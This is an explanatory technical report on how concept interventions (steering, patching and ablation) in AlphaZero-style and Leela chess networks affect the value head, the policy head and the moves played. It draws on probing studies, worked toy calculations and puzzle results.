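# How concept interventions affect the value head, the policy head and the moves played in AlphaZero-style networks

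## What are the two heads, and what does it mean to intervene on a concept?

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting from random moves with only the rules built in. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a design that later programs share, including the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero. A neural network takes a position as input and outputs an estimate of how the game will end and a probability for each legal move. A tree search combines these outputs over many positions to choose a move. Researchers have since looked inside such networks for counterparts of ideas that human players use, such as a pinned piece or an exposed king. Some have then changed the corresponding numbers in the network and recorded the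 effect on the outputs.

Suppose a researcher takes a middlegame position and alters a chess network's internal activations so that they represent more danger to the king of the side to move. In this invented example, the estimated chance of winning drops from 60% to 45%, but the most probable move is still the same rook move to an open file. Someone judging by the win estimate would probably conclude that the network uses king safety, while someone judging by the move might conclude that it doesn't, at least in this position. A search using both outputs from the altered network might choose a different move. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports a similar pattern for pins in a chess network that plays without search.

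### One network, two answers

The network is a function (p, v) = f(s). The input s contains the current position, a few preceding positions and details such as castling rights. The output p lists a probability pₐ for each move a. In AlphaZero's chess version, this list has 4,672 entries for conceivable moves; the program sets the entries for illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. The output v is a number between −1 and +1, the expected result for the side to move, where a loss counts −1, a draw 0 and a win +1.

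Many newer networks output separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss instead of v. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of this kind that is now part of Leela. Subtracting the loss probability from the win probability gives v, so probabilities of 50% for a win, 30% for a draw and 20% for a loss give v = 0.3.

The policy head and the value head share most of the network's computation. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examines an AlphaZero network in which the position passes through a shared trunk of 20 blocks of layers, each of which adds its result to the activations it receives. The trunk's final activations feed two small output modules: the policy head, which computes p, and the value head, which computes v. The Leela network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin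 and Samek, 2025) also has these two heads, but its trunk consists of 15 transformer layers and keeps 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In both networks, a change made inside the trunk reaches both heads, though it may affect them differently.

The heads learn from different targets. AlphaZero's training adjusts the network's weights θ to make this quantity small:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

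Here z is the final result of the game the position came from, so the first term penalises the value head for mispredicting that result. The second term compares the policy head's probabilities with π, the share of the search's visits that went to each move. If the search made 800 visits and 600 of them went to one move, the target for that move is 0.75. The third term only discourages large weights.

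The value head's target is one number for the whole position, while the policy head's target compares the available moves. In a position where every move loses, the search can still visit one move far more than the others, and training will then push the network toward a low v and a confident p. Both targets come from play with search. The value head learns to predict the results of games between players who search, and the policy head learns to predict, without searching, how a search would distribute its visits among the moves.

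### How the search arrives at a move

The search builds a tree of positions, with the current position at the root. On each pass, it follows moves down from the root until it reaches a position it has not evaluated before. It chooses each move using a formula that favors a high probability from the policy head, a good average value so far and few visits. It then runs the network on the new position. The policy head's probabilities become the prior for the moves from that position, meaning the initial preferences that guide later visits. The search passes the value back up the path to the root, reversing its sign at each step because the players alternate. It includes the value in each move's average and adds one to that move's visit count.

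Silver and colleagues ran this routine 800 times per move when training AlphaZero. During training, the program picked each move at random in proportion to the visit counts at the root, with noise added to the root's prior to encourage exploration. In matches it played the most visited move, as Leela does. AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for the conventional engine Stockfish, so it relied heavily on its network to select which moves to search.

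The value head's output for the root position applies equally to every move, so it does not by itself favour any of them. Moves at the root are distinguished by their priors and by the value head's outputs for the positions that follow them. A researcher who sees a lower v at the root therefore learns something about how the network evaluates that position, but very little yet about which move will be chosen.

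### What counts as a concept

Chess programmers had to define ideas like king safety exactly long before anyone looked for them in neural networks. Older versions of Stockfish scored a position with a formula that people wrote and tuned, largely by hand. Silver and colleagues describe it as a weighted sum of features φ(s), including material, mobility, pawn structure, the bishop pair and king safety. Researchers studying chess networks have since used Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero played against, as a source of concept definitions. McGrath and colleagues took its terms as their concepts, and Sandmann and colleagues did the same so that results could be compared.

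A concept here is a function c(s) that assigns a number to a position. The simplest concepts take two values, such as 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 if it does not. King safety is more complex. The Stockfish term depends on how many enemy pieces attack the squares around the king, which pieces they are, and the pawns that shelter it, according to the table of definitions in the preprint of McGrath and colleagues' *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). This term is one group of programmers' approximation of what players mean by king safety, and a grandmaster could reasonably disagree with its value for a given position. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their study that such terms are proxies and that a network probably encodes features that don't correspond exactly to them.

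*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses "concept" for any piece of knowledge that a vector of the network's activations can capture, including knowledge that no human has named. To keep the property separate from the vector, this report uses "concept" for a property that people can name and compute, and "concept direction" for a vector in activation space that is meant to represent more or less of that property. Whether a given vector does represent it has to be tested.

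### Finding a concept with a probe

Researchers usually search for a concept direction with a linear probe. They collect positions, compute c(s) for each, and record the network's activations h at some layer. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is as close as possible to c(s). For a yes-or-no concept, a logistic function turns the sum into a probability. Fitting the probe does not change the network. If the probe predicts the concept well on new positions, the layer carries the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, and w is a candidate for the concept direction. Another common method takes the average activations over positions that have the concept and subtracts the average over positions that lack it.

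McGrath and colleagues did this for AlphaZero on a large scale, and most later work on concepts in chess networks starts from their study. They drew positions from 100,000 human games, fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions, and tested it on a further 30,000. Besides the Stockfish terms, they wrote 116 concepts of their own, such as whether the side to move is in check or has a pawn pinned to its king. They repeated this at every depth of the trunk and at many points over a million training steps. To check that a probe's success depended on what AlphaZero had learned, they compared it with probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights.

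Probes could predict many concepts from the network's activations. For a good number of these, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it rose steeply with depth and levelled off around the tenth of the 20 blocks. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks either select moves or compute features that weren't on their list. But after about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later layers, so information that a probe finds halfway up the trunk may not reach the heads in the same form.

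McGrath and colleagues examined the most extreme errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula is reliable only when no captures are pending; its search handles those separately. This suggests that AlphaZero's activations already reflected the capture. If so, the probe was tracking something slightly different from the concept it was named after.

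The probes in McGrath and colleagues' study read the network's trunk, so they don't directly measure either the value head or the choice of moves. A separate regression predicts the value head's output from the concepts. Material accounts for much of the value early in training, and mobility and king safety gain weight later. The comparison of AlphaZero's openings with the history of human opening play uses the policy head's probabilities, but for particular moves rather than concepts. The study therefore measures an association between king safety and the evaluation, but no comparable association between king safety and the choice of move. McGrath and colleagues examine only the network, without search, and they point out that the move with the highest prior is not necessarily the one AlphaZero would play.

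### Why a readable concept may be idle

McGrath and colleagues state that methods of this kind show correlation, not causation. This applies to the regression on the value head, which shows that positions with safer kings tend to receive higher values. The value head could be using king safety itself or something that usually accompanies it.

The forum post *the king token* shows how easily such confusions arise. It looks for king safety in the activations that a chess transformer keeps for the king's square. The strongest pattern of variation there picked out positions where the king was in check from heavy pieces and had to move. This at first looked like a representation of king safety, but the post concludes that large activations on the king's square are unsurprising in such positions and aren't evidence of anything subtler. A probe for "king danger" could score well just by detecting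 checks.

Even when an intervention targets the right concept, the outputs may hardly depend on it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses a probe to predict the board from the activations of models trained to continue sequences of moves. The probe's gradient, the direction in activation space that changes its board prediction fastest, is almost at right angles to the gradient of the model's next-move prediction. A small push along the probe's gradient would therefore barely change the next-move prediction. The gradients remained almost at right angles even when the probe and the model were trained jointly in the hope of linking the two predictions.

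Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence in *Playing Dumb*, a study of Maia-2, a transformer that predicts a human player's move from the position and the player's rating. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate on average, and a typical concept's accuracy varied by little more than half a percentage point across rating settings. Over the same positions, Maia-2's rate of best moves rose from 14% for ratings below 1200 to 89% for ratings from 1800 to 1999.

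Jiao and colleagues then froze everything except the policy head and retrained that head for individual concepts, which raised the lowest group from 14% to 83%. The trunk's final activations therefore already contained the information needed for the better moves, but the original head had not used it to choose them. Because the positions were selected for showing a change of move, the size of the gap is not typical of chess in general. The result also does not show that the policy head is the cause, since the rating enters Maia-2 through the trunk, as Jiao and colleagues stress. But it is hard to treat a good probe score as a sign that the network uses a concept to choose its move.

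One response is to test the agent's behaviour as well as probing it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) does this for an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. It checks whether the agent plays the moves a concept implies, and concludes that the agent both represents and uses many human concepts. Both the probes and the behavioural tests gave weaker results for "dead cells", where a stone can no longer affect the result, perhaps because a wasted move does no harm when the game is already decided. Behavioural tests give more direct evidence of use than probes do, but an agent can play the move a concept implies for some other reason. The paper leaves causal tests to future work.

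### Changing a concept

In a causal test, the researcher intervenes by changing activations while the network is computing, then lets the remaining layers run as usual and compares the outputs with those of an undisturbed run. Researchers mainly use three techniques.

**Steering** adds a multiple of a concept direction to the network's activations. The simplest version is h′ = h + α · w/‖w‖, where h is the original activations and w is the concept direction. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) gives this formula for changing a network's internal representation of the board. The size of α sets the strength of the change, and its sign determines whether the network gets more or less of the concept.

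**Activation patching** runs the network on two positions and copies activations from one run into the same place in the other. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues copied activations from Leela's run on a slightly altered, "corrupted" position into its run on the original and measured how much the output changed.

**Ablation** removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero or an average. Sandmann and colleagues, following Jenner and colleagues, set a single entry to zero in one of Leela's attention tables. Each of the table's 4,096 entries controls how much information passes from one square to another.

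The choice of technique affects what a result can mean. Steering isolates one direction, but a large α can push the activations to values that no real position would produce. The source of the direction also matters. A probe's weights describe what can be read from the activations, whereas Sandmann and colleagues compute their steering directions from the policy's gradient, so those directions are bound to affect the moves to some degree. Patching uses activations from an actual run of the network, but it carries over any other differences between the two positions along with the concept. Ablation can show that an output depends on some component, but it doesn't show how the output would change if the concept were stronger.

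Whatever the technique, an intervention can affect the evaluation, the top move and the played move. The evaluation is v or the win, draw and loss probabilities for the position. It can change by any amount, so even a weak intervention tends to affect it. The top move is the move with the highest policy probability before any search. It changes only if the intervention closes the margin between the first move and the second, so the probabilities can shift a good deal without changing the top move. An evaluation-only effect changes the predicted outcome but not the top move, as in the example of the endangered king, and a move-only effect does the reverse. The played move is the one the whole system chooses after searching with a given node budget, the number of positions it may evaluate. To measure the effect on the played move, a researcher has to decide whether to alter the activations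 only at the root or at every position the search evaluates.

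## Why can an intervention move one head and leave the other alone?

Both heads compute their outputs from the same trunk activations, but each responds to only some directions of change in them, and those directions can differ between the heads. An intervention can therefore change one head's output without changing the other's. For small interventions, two short formulas show why.

### The first-order formulas

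Write the trunk's final activations as one long vector h, and let an intervention add a small vector d to it. The gradient of the value, ∇v, lists how fast v rises with each entry of h. The value then changes by approximately

Δv ≈ ∇v · d

For a given length of d, this change is largest when d points along the gradient and zero when d is perpendicular to it.

The policy head works in two steps. It first computes an unrestricted score for each legal move m, the move's logit lₘ. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: pₘ is exp(lₘ) divided by the sum of the same exponential over all legal moves. That sum cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so the log-odds between moves 1 and 2, log(p₁/p₂), are simply l₁ − l₂. The intervention changes them by about

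Δ log(p₁/p₂) ≈ (∇l₁ − ∇l₂) · d

Any shift that d applies equally to both logits cancels in their difference, but the value formula has no such subtraction. So d can affect the evaluation alone if it has a component along ∇v but shifts all the logits by nearly the same amount. It can affect the moves alone if it is perpendicular to ∇v but not to ∇l₁ − ∇l₂.

A large network has many directions that can change one head's output without changing the other's. With 35 legal moves, keeping the policy fixed imposes 34 conditions on d. The trunk of the Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues studied ends in 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers, so at least 49,118 independent directions satisfy all 34 conditions. Some of those directions change the value, unless ∇v is a combination of the gradients of the 34 logit differences. This shows only that one-sided effects are possible, not that they are likely for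 a concept direction, since a concept that bears on the result of the game will often bear on the choice of move as well.

The formulas also hold only for small d. Sandmann and colleagues steer with vectors 0.25 to 1.5 times as long as the average activation vector. These vectors are not small, so the formulas may predict the size of their effects badly.

### Two toy cases

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes the standard AlphaZero network, whose policy head ends in a linear layer that outputs the logits. The value head ends in a single number u, which the tanh function maps to the range from −1 to +1. For example, a level position might have two legal moves with logits 1.0 and 1.4, and a u of 0.

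| | Logits | Probabilities | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.0 and 1.4 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0 |
| Common shift | 1.8 and 2.2 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Separating shift | 1.6 and 0.8 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0 |

The common shift raises both logits by 0.8 and raises u from 0 to 0.5. Both exponentials grow by the same factor, exp(0.8), which cancels in the softmax, so the policy does not change. This is exact for a common shift of any size and for any number of moves. The value rises from 0 to tanh(0.5) = 0.46. The first-order formula gives 0.5 because tanh has a slope of 1 at zero, and the result is slightly too high because the formula leaves out the curvature of tanh.

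The separating shift uses a direction d perpendicular to the value gradient ∇v, so the value does not change. The log-odds of the first move over the second rise from −0.4 to +0.8, which raises the first move's probability from 0.40 to 0.69 and makes it the top move.

### Concepts that all moves share and concepts that separate them

The same cancellation occurs in the game itself. Suppose White is a rook ahead and no available move wins or loses anything. The extra rook raises White's expected result whatever White plays, so it affects the evaluation but gives White no reason to prefer one move to another. If one of two moves would expose White's king, king safety gives White a reason to prefer the other.

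Training targets for the policy have this property too. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, train programs for five board games without any search. Their target for the policy is

π′(m) ∝ exp[(Q(m) + β log π(m)) / (α + β)]

where Q(m) is the expected result after move m, π is the current policy, and α and β set how varied the new policy should be and how close it should stay to the old one. Adding 0.3 to every Q(m) multiplies every term by the same factor and leaves π′ unchanged. Ota and colleagues point to earlier work showing that AlphaZero approximately solves an optimization problem of a related kind, so a lead that all moves share should have little direct influence on AlphaZero's policy target either.

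The argument originated outside board games. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with two levels of the video game Ninja. The levels open with essentially the same scene on different backgrounds, and the best action in both is to move right. A trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. Because the reward shrinks with delay, the shorter level has the higher value. A network can learn to predict this difference from the background colour. Changing how the network represents that colour would then change the predicted value without giving the network any reason to act differently.

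Sandmann and colleagues' measure of "concept preference" makes the distinction exact for chess. For each move they compute Δcₘ, the change in concept c that the move brings about, and average it using the policy's probabilities. Their steering direction is the gradient of this average, which works out as

Σₘ pₘ (Δcₘ − average) ∇lₘ

If every legal move changes the concept by the same amount, as with a fixed material lead, each bracket is zero and the position contributes nothing to the direction. The endgame versions of Stockfish's queen and space terms are an extreme case in their data. They are zero in every position, so the method yields no steering direction for them.

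Two experiments labeled "more king safety" can therefore do different things. Adding a probe's direction should make the network represent the king as safer now, which is a fact about the position that all the moves share, so it should mainly affect the evaluation. Adding Sandmann and colleagues' direction, which comes from the policy's gradient, makes the policy favor moves that increase king safety, so it should mainly affect the choice of move.

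A shared concept can still influence the choice by changing how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the value is tanh of White's advantage, a quiet move keeps the advantage as it is, and a sharp move raises or lowers it by 1 with equal probability. At an advantage of 0, the moves are equally good. At 1, the quiet move is worth 0.76 and the sharp one 0.48, so the quiet move is better. At −1, they are worth −0.76 and −0.48, so the sharp move is better. A material lead can therefore affect the choice of move, though it need not, even when White starts with the same lead whichever move is played.

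Some concepts separate moves. For example, if two rook moves are almost equally good and differ only in how well they shelter the king, changing the weight given to shelter can reverse their order while the position remains worth about the same. Under the Bellman equation, the value of a position should equal the average of the values its moves lead to, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each. In the second toy case, the first move gains 0.29 in probability. If it leads to a value only 0.02 higher than its rival does, the position's value should rise by less than 0.01, so an unchanged value is almost correct. If the first move wins and the second loses, the value should rise by 0.58, and an unchanged value is inconsistent with the new policy.

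Nothing in the network prevents the policy and value heads from contradicting each other. As Sandmann and colleagues note, the Bellman equation is a theoretical property that the training loss does not explicitly impose, and the heads satisfy it only approximately even without an intervention. If an intervention changes the move but not the value estimate, the two moves may have been nearly equivalent, or the intervention may have pushed the heads out of agreement.

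*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction between static concepts, which are present in a single position, and dynamic concepts, which appear over a sequence of positions. In one of its examples, most players would capture a pawn with the rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. A dynamic concept like this gives a reason to play some continuations and not others, so it could plausibly help distinguish between moves. Static concepts can also differ from move to move. King safety, for example, is static because a program can compute it from one position, but moves often change it.

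### Margins and saturated outputs

Even when an intervention changes both heads, the usual measurements can show a change in only one. One of these measurements is whether the top move changes, which happens only if the intervention shifts the policy enough for another move to overtake it. Sandmann and colleagues report that on the puzzles the Leela network solves, the median probability of the solution is about 0.80. At that median, the second move has a probability of at most 0.205, so the solution leads by at least 1.36 in log-odds. An intervention could shift the log-odds by 1, enough to take a move from 50% to 73% against a single rival, without changing the top move. If it also changed the value visibly, it would seem to affect only the value head.

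At the other extreme, a tiny intervention is enough to change the top move. In one of Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, a queen sacrifice forces mate in two. The network gives it a probability of 35.99%, against 36.12% for a quiet pawn move, a margin of less than 0.004 in log-odds. The value head, however, gives a 99.3% chance of winning after the sacrifice and 0.2% after the pawn move. Almost any intervention that favours the sacrifice would make it the top move, and the evaluation of the current position might not change noticeably.

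When two moves are nearly tied, the network's top move can change without any intervention. Sandmann and colleagues ran the same network in the chess engine and in their own program, and the top moves agreed in at least 99.58% of puzzles. Every disagreement was a near-tie in which small numerical differences between the programs changed the top move.

Narrow margins can also inflate counts of changed moves. Sandmann and colleagues cut an attention entry that carries information about a later move in the solution, and read the policy one layer before the end. The correct move was no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the puzzles they selected for this test. As a control, they cut the other entry with the most attention, which displaced the correct move in 5.8% of puzzles but lowered its log-odds by more than 1 in only 1.4%. They attribute the control's changes to narrow margins, since the correct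 move's median probability at that layer was 0.39. The first entry still clearly matters more than the control.

The value has a similar problem near its limits. The slope of tanh is 1 − v², which is 1 in a level position and about 0.07 when v is 0.964. The rise of 0.5 in u that took the value from 0 to 0.46 would take it only from 0.964 to 0.987 if u started at 2, which is about a twentieth of the effect. An intervention in a winning position can therefore appear to change only the move, because the value is already close to its maximum. Probabilities also change less near 0% and 100%. A drop in log-odds from 5 to 4 lowers a move's probability only from 99.3% to 98.2%. Recording u and the logits avoids both distortions.

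When a value head outputs win, draw and loss probabilities, an intervention can also change them without changing v, the win probability minus the loss probability. If it turns 20% wins, 60% draws and 20% losses into 40%, 20% and 40%, v stays at zero, although the predicted chance of a decisive game doubles. The three probabilities also come from a softmax, so adding the same amount to all three logits has no effect on them, just as in the policy.

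### How the heads read the board

The designs of the heads also create one-sided effects, some of them exact. The policy head in the Leela network of Sandmann and colleagues scores pairs of squares. It processes each square's 768 numbers separately to compute two vectors: sᵢ for square i as the start of a move and tᵢ for square i as a destination. The logit of a move from square i to square j is the dot product sᵢ · tⱼ, with extra terms for pawn promotions. The head discards illegal moves before applying the softmax.

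The value head reduces each square to 32 numbers and joins the results from all 64 squares into one vector of 2,048. It compresses this vector to 128 numbers and then to three logits for win, draw and loss. Every square can affect the evaluation, including squares that play no part in any legal move.

No legal move starts or ends on the opponent's king's square, because the rules never allow a player to capture the king. Given the network's design, changing the trunk's *final* activations on that square therefore has no effect on the policy, but it can change the value. A researcher who edited "danger to the enemy king" in those activations would find that the edit affected only the evaluation in every position, whatever role the concept plays in choosing moves. The same edit a few layers earlier could affect the moves, since the remaining attention layers would carry it to other squares.

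The newer design of Monroe and colleagues has a similar policy head, but its value head begins by averaging the final activations over the 64 squares. Adding a vector to the activations of one square and subtracting it from those of another therefore leaves the average and the value unchanged. The same edit generally changes the policy if pieces can move from or to those squares. The older value head keeps the squares separate, so the two changes would not normally cancel.

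It is hard to shift all the logits by exactly the same amount, as in the first toy case, when the policy head scores pairs of squares. Sandmann and colleagues add the same vector to all 64 squares. If the head's first step were linear, this would add a vector e to every sᵢ and a vector f to every tⱼ. The logit of each move would then change by sᵢ · f + e · tⱼ + e · f. Only the last term is the same for all moves. The first depends on which piece moves and the second on where it goes, so adding the same vector to every square will normally reorder the moves at least slightly. The value head's response depends on the sum of its gradients on the 64 squares, where positive and negative contributions can cancel.

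Finally, a researcher may intervene after the two heads branch off from the trunk. In one experiment with search, Sandmann and colleagues took the policy from the trunk's second-last layer and left the value head connected to the full network. Jiao and colleagues retrained Maia-2's policy head and kept everything else frozen. These changes cannot affect the value head's output for a given position, so an unchanged value is not evidence that the evaluation ignores a concept. They can still show how the policy depends on the activations it receives.

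### What training does to shared layers

AlphaZero adjusts its trunk to reduce the errors of both heads, so the trunk has to supply the information each head needs. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied the same arrangement, calling the part that chooses actions the actor and the part that predicts future reward the critic. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, the two have related but not identical needs, and the shared layers can end up good for one and poor for the other if one training signal dominates.

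*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the agent only needs to know whether the part in front of it is defective. To predict its future reward, it needs to know how many parts are left. If its representation kept only what the critic needs, the agent could not tell defective parts from good ones, and its best policy would be to reject every part, because accepting a defective one ends the episode. In a shared network that represented both facts, changing the represented number of parts left would change the predicted value but give no reason to change the action.

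Garcin and colleagues then trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and compared agents whose actor and critic shared a representation with agents whose actor and critic had separate ones. They measured mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. Compared with the shared representation, the separate actor representation held 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the separate critic representation held 48% less. Information about whether two moments were consecutive was 324% higher in the critic's representation and 96% lower in the actor's.

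Information about the value itself, however, rose in both representations, by 41% in the critic's and 37% in the actor's. Garcin and colleagues attribute the actor's gain to the experience the agents collected. In their account, the critic's estimates influence which behavior training reinforces, and the resulting behavior led to observations that contained more information about the value. Two heads can therefore rely on different features and still have much in common.

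The reasons for sharing layers also suggest that the two heads use overlapping features. Raileanu and Fergus report that earlier agents learned much worse when the policy and the value were simply given separate networks, because the policy's training signal was too sparse and noisy to build good features. They trained their policy network to also predict each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behavior. This signal is relative, like the differences between logits.

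*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) uses a network for Procgen in which a single set of 256 features feeds one policy head, but the value prediction also depends on the identity of the current level. One version has a separate value head for each level. Changing the level's label while keeping the features fixed can therefore change the value but not the policy.

Training both parts on the same layers can also cause direct conflict. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) reports that training collapsed when the actor and the critic both updated a shared transformer. Training was stable when only the actor updated the shared layers or when each had its own transformer. This result may not carry over to AlphaZero, whose heads both learn from records of finished games. In the study, the critic learned partly from its own predictions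 and the actor learned from the critic, which can make training unstable in ways AlphaZero avoids.

One of these studies, Norton's *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), does intervene on a shared layer. Norton trained agents to play the video game Pong, keeping the layers that process the image at their random starting values. In one agent, only three of the 64 neurons in the next layer were active, and Norton divides them into neurons that distinguish between actions and neurons that encode the value. Switching off all the active neurons reduced Pong agents of this kind to random play, but this does not show whether the two roles can be changed separately. The neurons also feed another layer that both heads take as input, so changing a neuron that encodes the value can still influence the actions.

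## How far do the two heads disagree before anyone intervenes?

Researchers need to know how much the two heads disagreed before an intervention to judge whether it pushed them apart. The policy head may already favour a winning move while the value head predicts a loss. Raising the value in such a position would bring the heads closer together, even though this would count as an evaluation-only effect. Researchers have measured this baseline disagreement in small games whose correct results are known, and in chess puzzles.

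### Small games with known results

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. All three games are solved, so the researchers could compare the value head's predictions with the true results.

Grupen and colleagues checked every legal position in ordinary tic-tac-toe. With search, the trained program played optimally against a perfect opponent, but its value head made serious errors. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and true results, so predicting a certain loss in a won position gives an error of 4. A noticeable group of positions had errors above 3.5, where the network confidently predicted a loss in a won position, or the reverse. Errors were largest in positions that the training games had rarely or never reached.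 In many positions, the policy chose the winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The researchers say that such contradictions are frequent, but they report no count of positions where the move was correct and the value was wrong, so the study doesn't establish how common these are.

They attribute the disagreement to AlphaZero's training loss, which has no term comparing the two outputs. Training can therefore correct the policy in some position and leave the value wrong. Anyone who looks only at the games can miss this, because search can still find the best move when some of the network's values are badly off.

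To put a number on the misalignment, Grupen and colleagues turn the value head into a second policy. For each legal move a, the value head evaluates the position that the move leads to, and the second policy is

π_v(a) = exp(vₐ) / Σ_b exp(v_b)

where vₐ is the value of that position for the player making the move. They compare π_v with π_p, the share of the search's visits that each move received, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

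D(π_p‖π_v) = Σₐ π_p(a) log[π_p(a) / π_v(a)]

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. It grows when π_p puts a lot of probability on moves that π_v gives little.

This measure compares the search's choice of move with the values of the positions that follow, and the policy head influences it only through the search. It therefore doesn't capture the contradiction in the tic-tac-toe positions, where the policy and the value conflict at a single position. It also penalises decisive play, so a network that makes no errors can appear misaligned. Values lie between −1 and +1, so π_v can make one move at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely as another. If one of the seven moves in a Connect Four position wins and the other six lose, and the search and the value head are both perfect, π_p gives the winning move a probability of 1, π_v gives it 0.55, and the divergence is 0.59. If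 all seven moves were equally good and the search settled on one of them, the divergence would be log 7, or about 1.95.

The two larger games have too many positions to check one by one, so Grupen and colleagues searched for positions with large value errors. They made a trained program play the move it rated least promising at every turn for 100,000 games, and collected the endgame positions in which the value's squared error exceeded 1. The average divergence was 1.41 over 10,241 such positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 0.975 over 52,768 in Connect Four. Because these positions were selected for their large value errors, the divergence in ordinary positions could be much lower.

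VISA-VIS, the paper's altered training method, sometimes picks self-play moves from π_v instead of from the visit counts, so the value head's errors affect the games that the network learns from. For each training position, it also adds the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy whose value differs most from the original's. On the same selected positions, the divergence fell by 76% to 0.327 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and by 56.5% to 0.425 in Connect Four. The average value error roughly halved, from 2.63 to 1.20 in tic-tac-toe and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four.

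The fall in value error is good evidence that training can correct much of the problem. The fall in divergence is harder to interpret, because a search that spread its visits more evenly would also lower it. In one of the paper's comparisons, a version of AlphaZero that began its tic-tac-toe games from random positions made no very large value errors, yet its divergence was higher than the standard version's. Grupen and colleagues conclude that accurate values are not enough to align the heads, but accurate values combined with a decisive search would produce a high divergence anyway.

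### Forgotten puzzles in Leela

Sandmann and colleagues provide more detailed evidence from a much stronger network, the Leela model with 15 transformer layers. They obtain a policy from each layer by removing what all the later layers would add and applying the policy head to the result, a technique called the logit lens. In some puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final output does not. They call these forgotten puzzles and found them in every Leela network they examined.

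About 900,000 Lichess puzzles yielded 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. Each has a single best line of at least three moves, and a weaker network gives the first of those moves a probability below 5%. In the forgotten puzzles, the full network must also give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves have been played, so it goes wrong only at the start of the line. Most of the solutions involve a sacrifice (87.3%), and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network prefers a quiet move. Both steering and search can recover the winning move in most of them.

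The value head appears to contradict the policy in these puzzles. In 97.0% of them, it gives the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy's top-ranked move. This could mean that the network evaluates the winning move correctly but its policy doesn't reflect that evaluation.

But the value head gave those two evaluations for positions one move later, which the policy head did not have as input when it ranked the moves. At the puzzle position itself, the value head gives forgotten puzzles an average of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss, compared with an average win probability of 63.0% for solved puzzles. So with the same input, both heads miss the win in a forgotten puzzle. Once the winning move is on the board, the value head's average win probability rises to 75.6%.

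This rise is less surprising because the condition on later moves selects puzzles in which the network plays the continuation well. Neither the 75.6% nor the 97.0% is an estimate for chess positions in general.

### Does the value fit the policy?

A player who usually misses a win should not expect to win very often, so a low value at the puzzle position could be consistent with the policy. Sandmann and colleagues test this with the Bellman equation introduced earlier:

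V(s) = Σₘ π(m) × V(after m)

V(s) is the player's chance of winning from position s, π(m) is the probability that the player chooses move m, and V(after m) is the same player's chance of winning after playing m. The same equation holds for draws and losses.

After m the opponent is the side to move, so the calculation has to swap the value head's win and loss probabilities before averaging.

Sandmann and colleagues calculated the right-hand side for every puzzle from the policy head's probabilities and the value head's outputs one move ahead. They then compared it with the value head's output for the puzzle position.

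| Puzzles | Estimate | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Value head at the puzzle position | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% |
| Forgotten | Average over the moves | 23.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% |
| Solved | Value head at the puzzle position | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% |
| Solved | Average over the moves | 70.4% | 13.6% | 16.0% |

The two win probabilities differ by 1.4 percentage points for forgotten puzzles and 7.4 points for solved ones. In both groups, the direct output gives a draw a higher probability than the average over the moves does. For forgotten puzzles, v is −0.15 from the direct output and −0.18 from the average. For solved puzzles, the values are 0.48 and 0.54.

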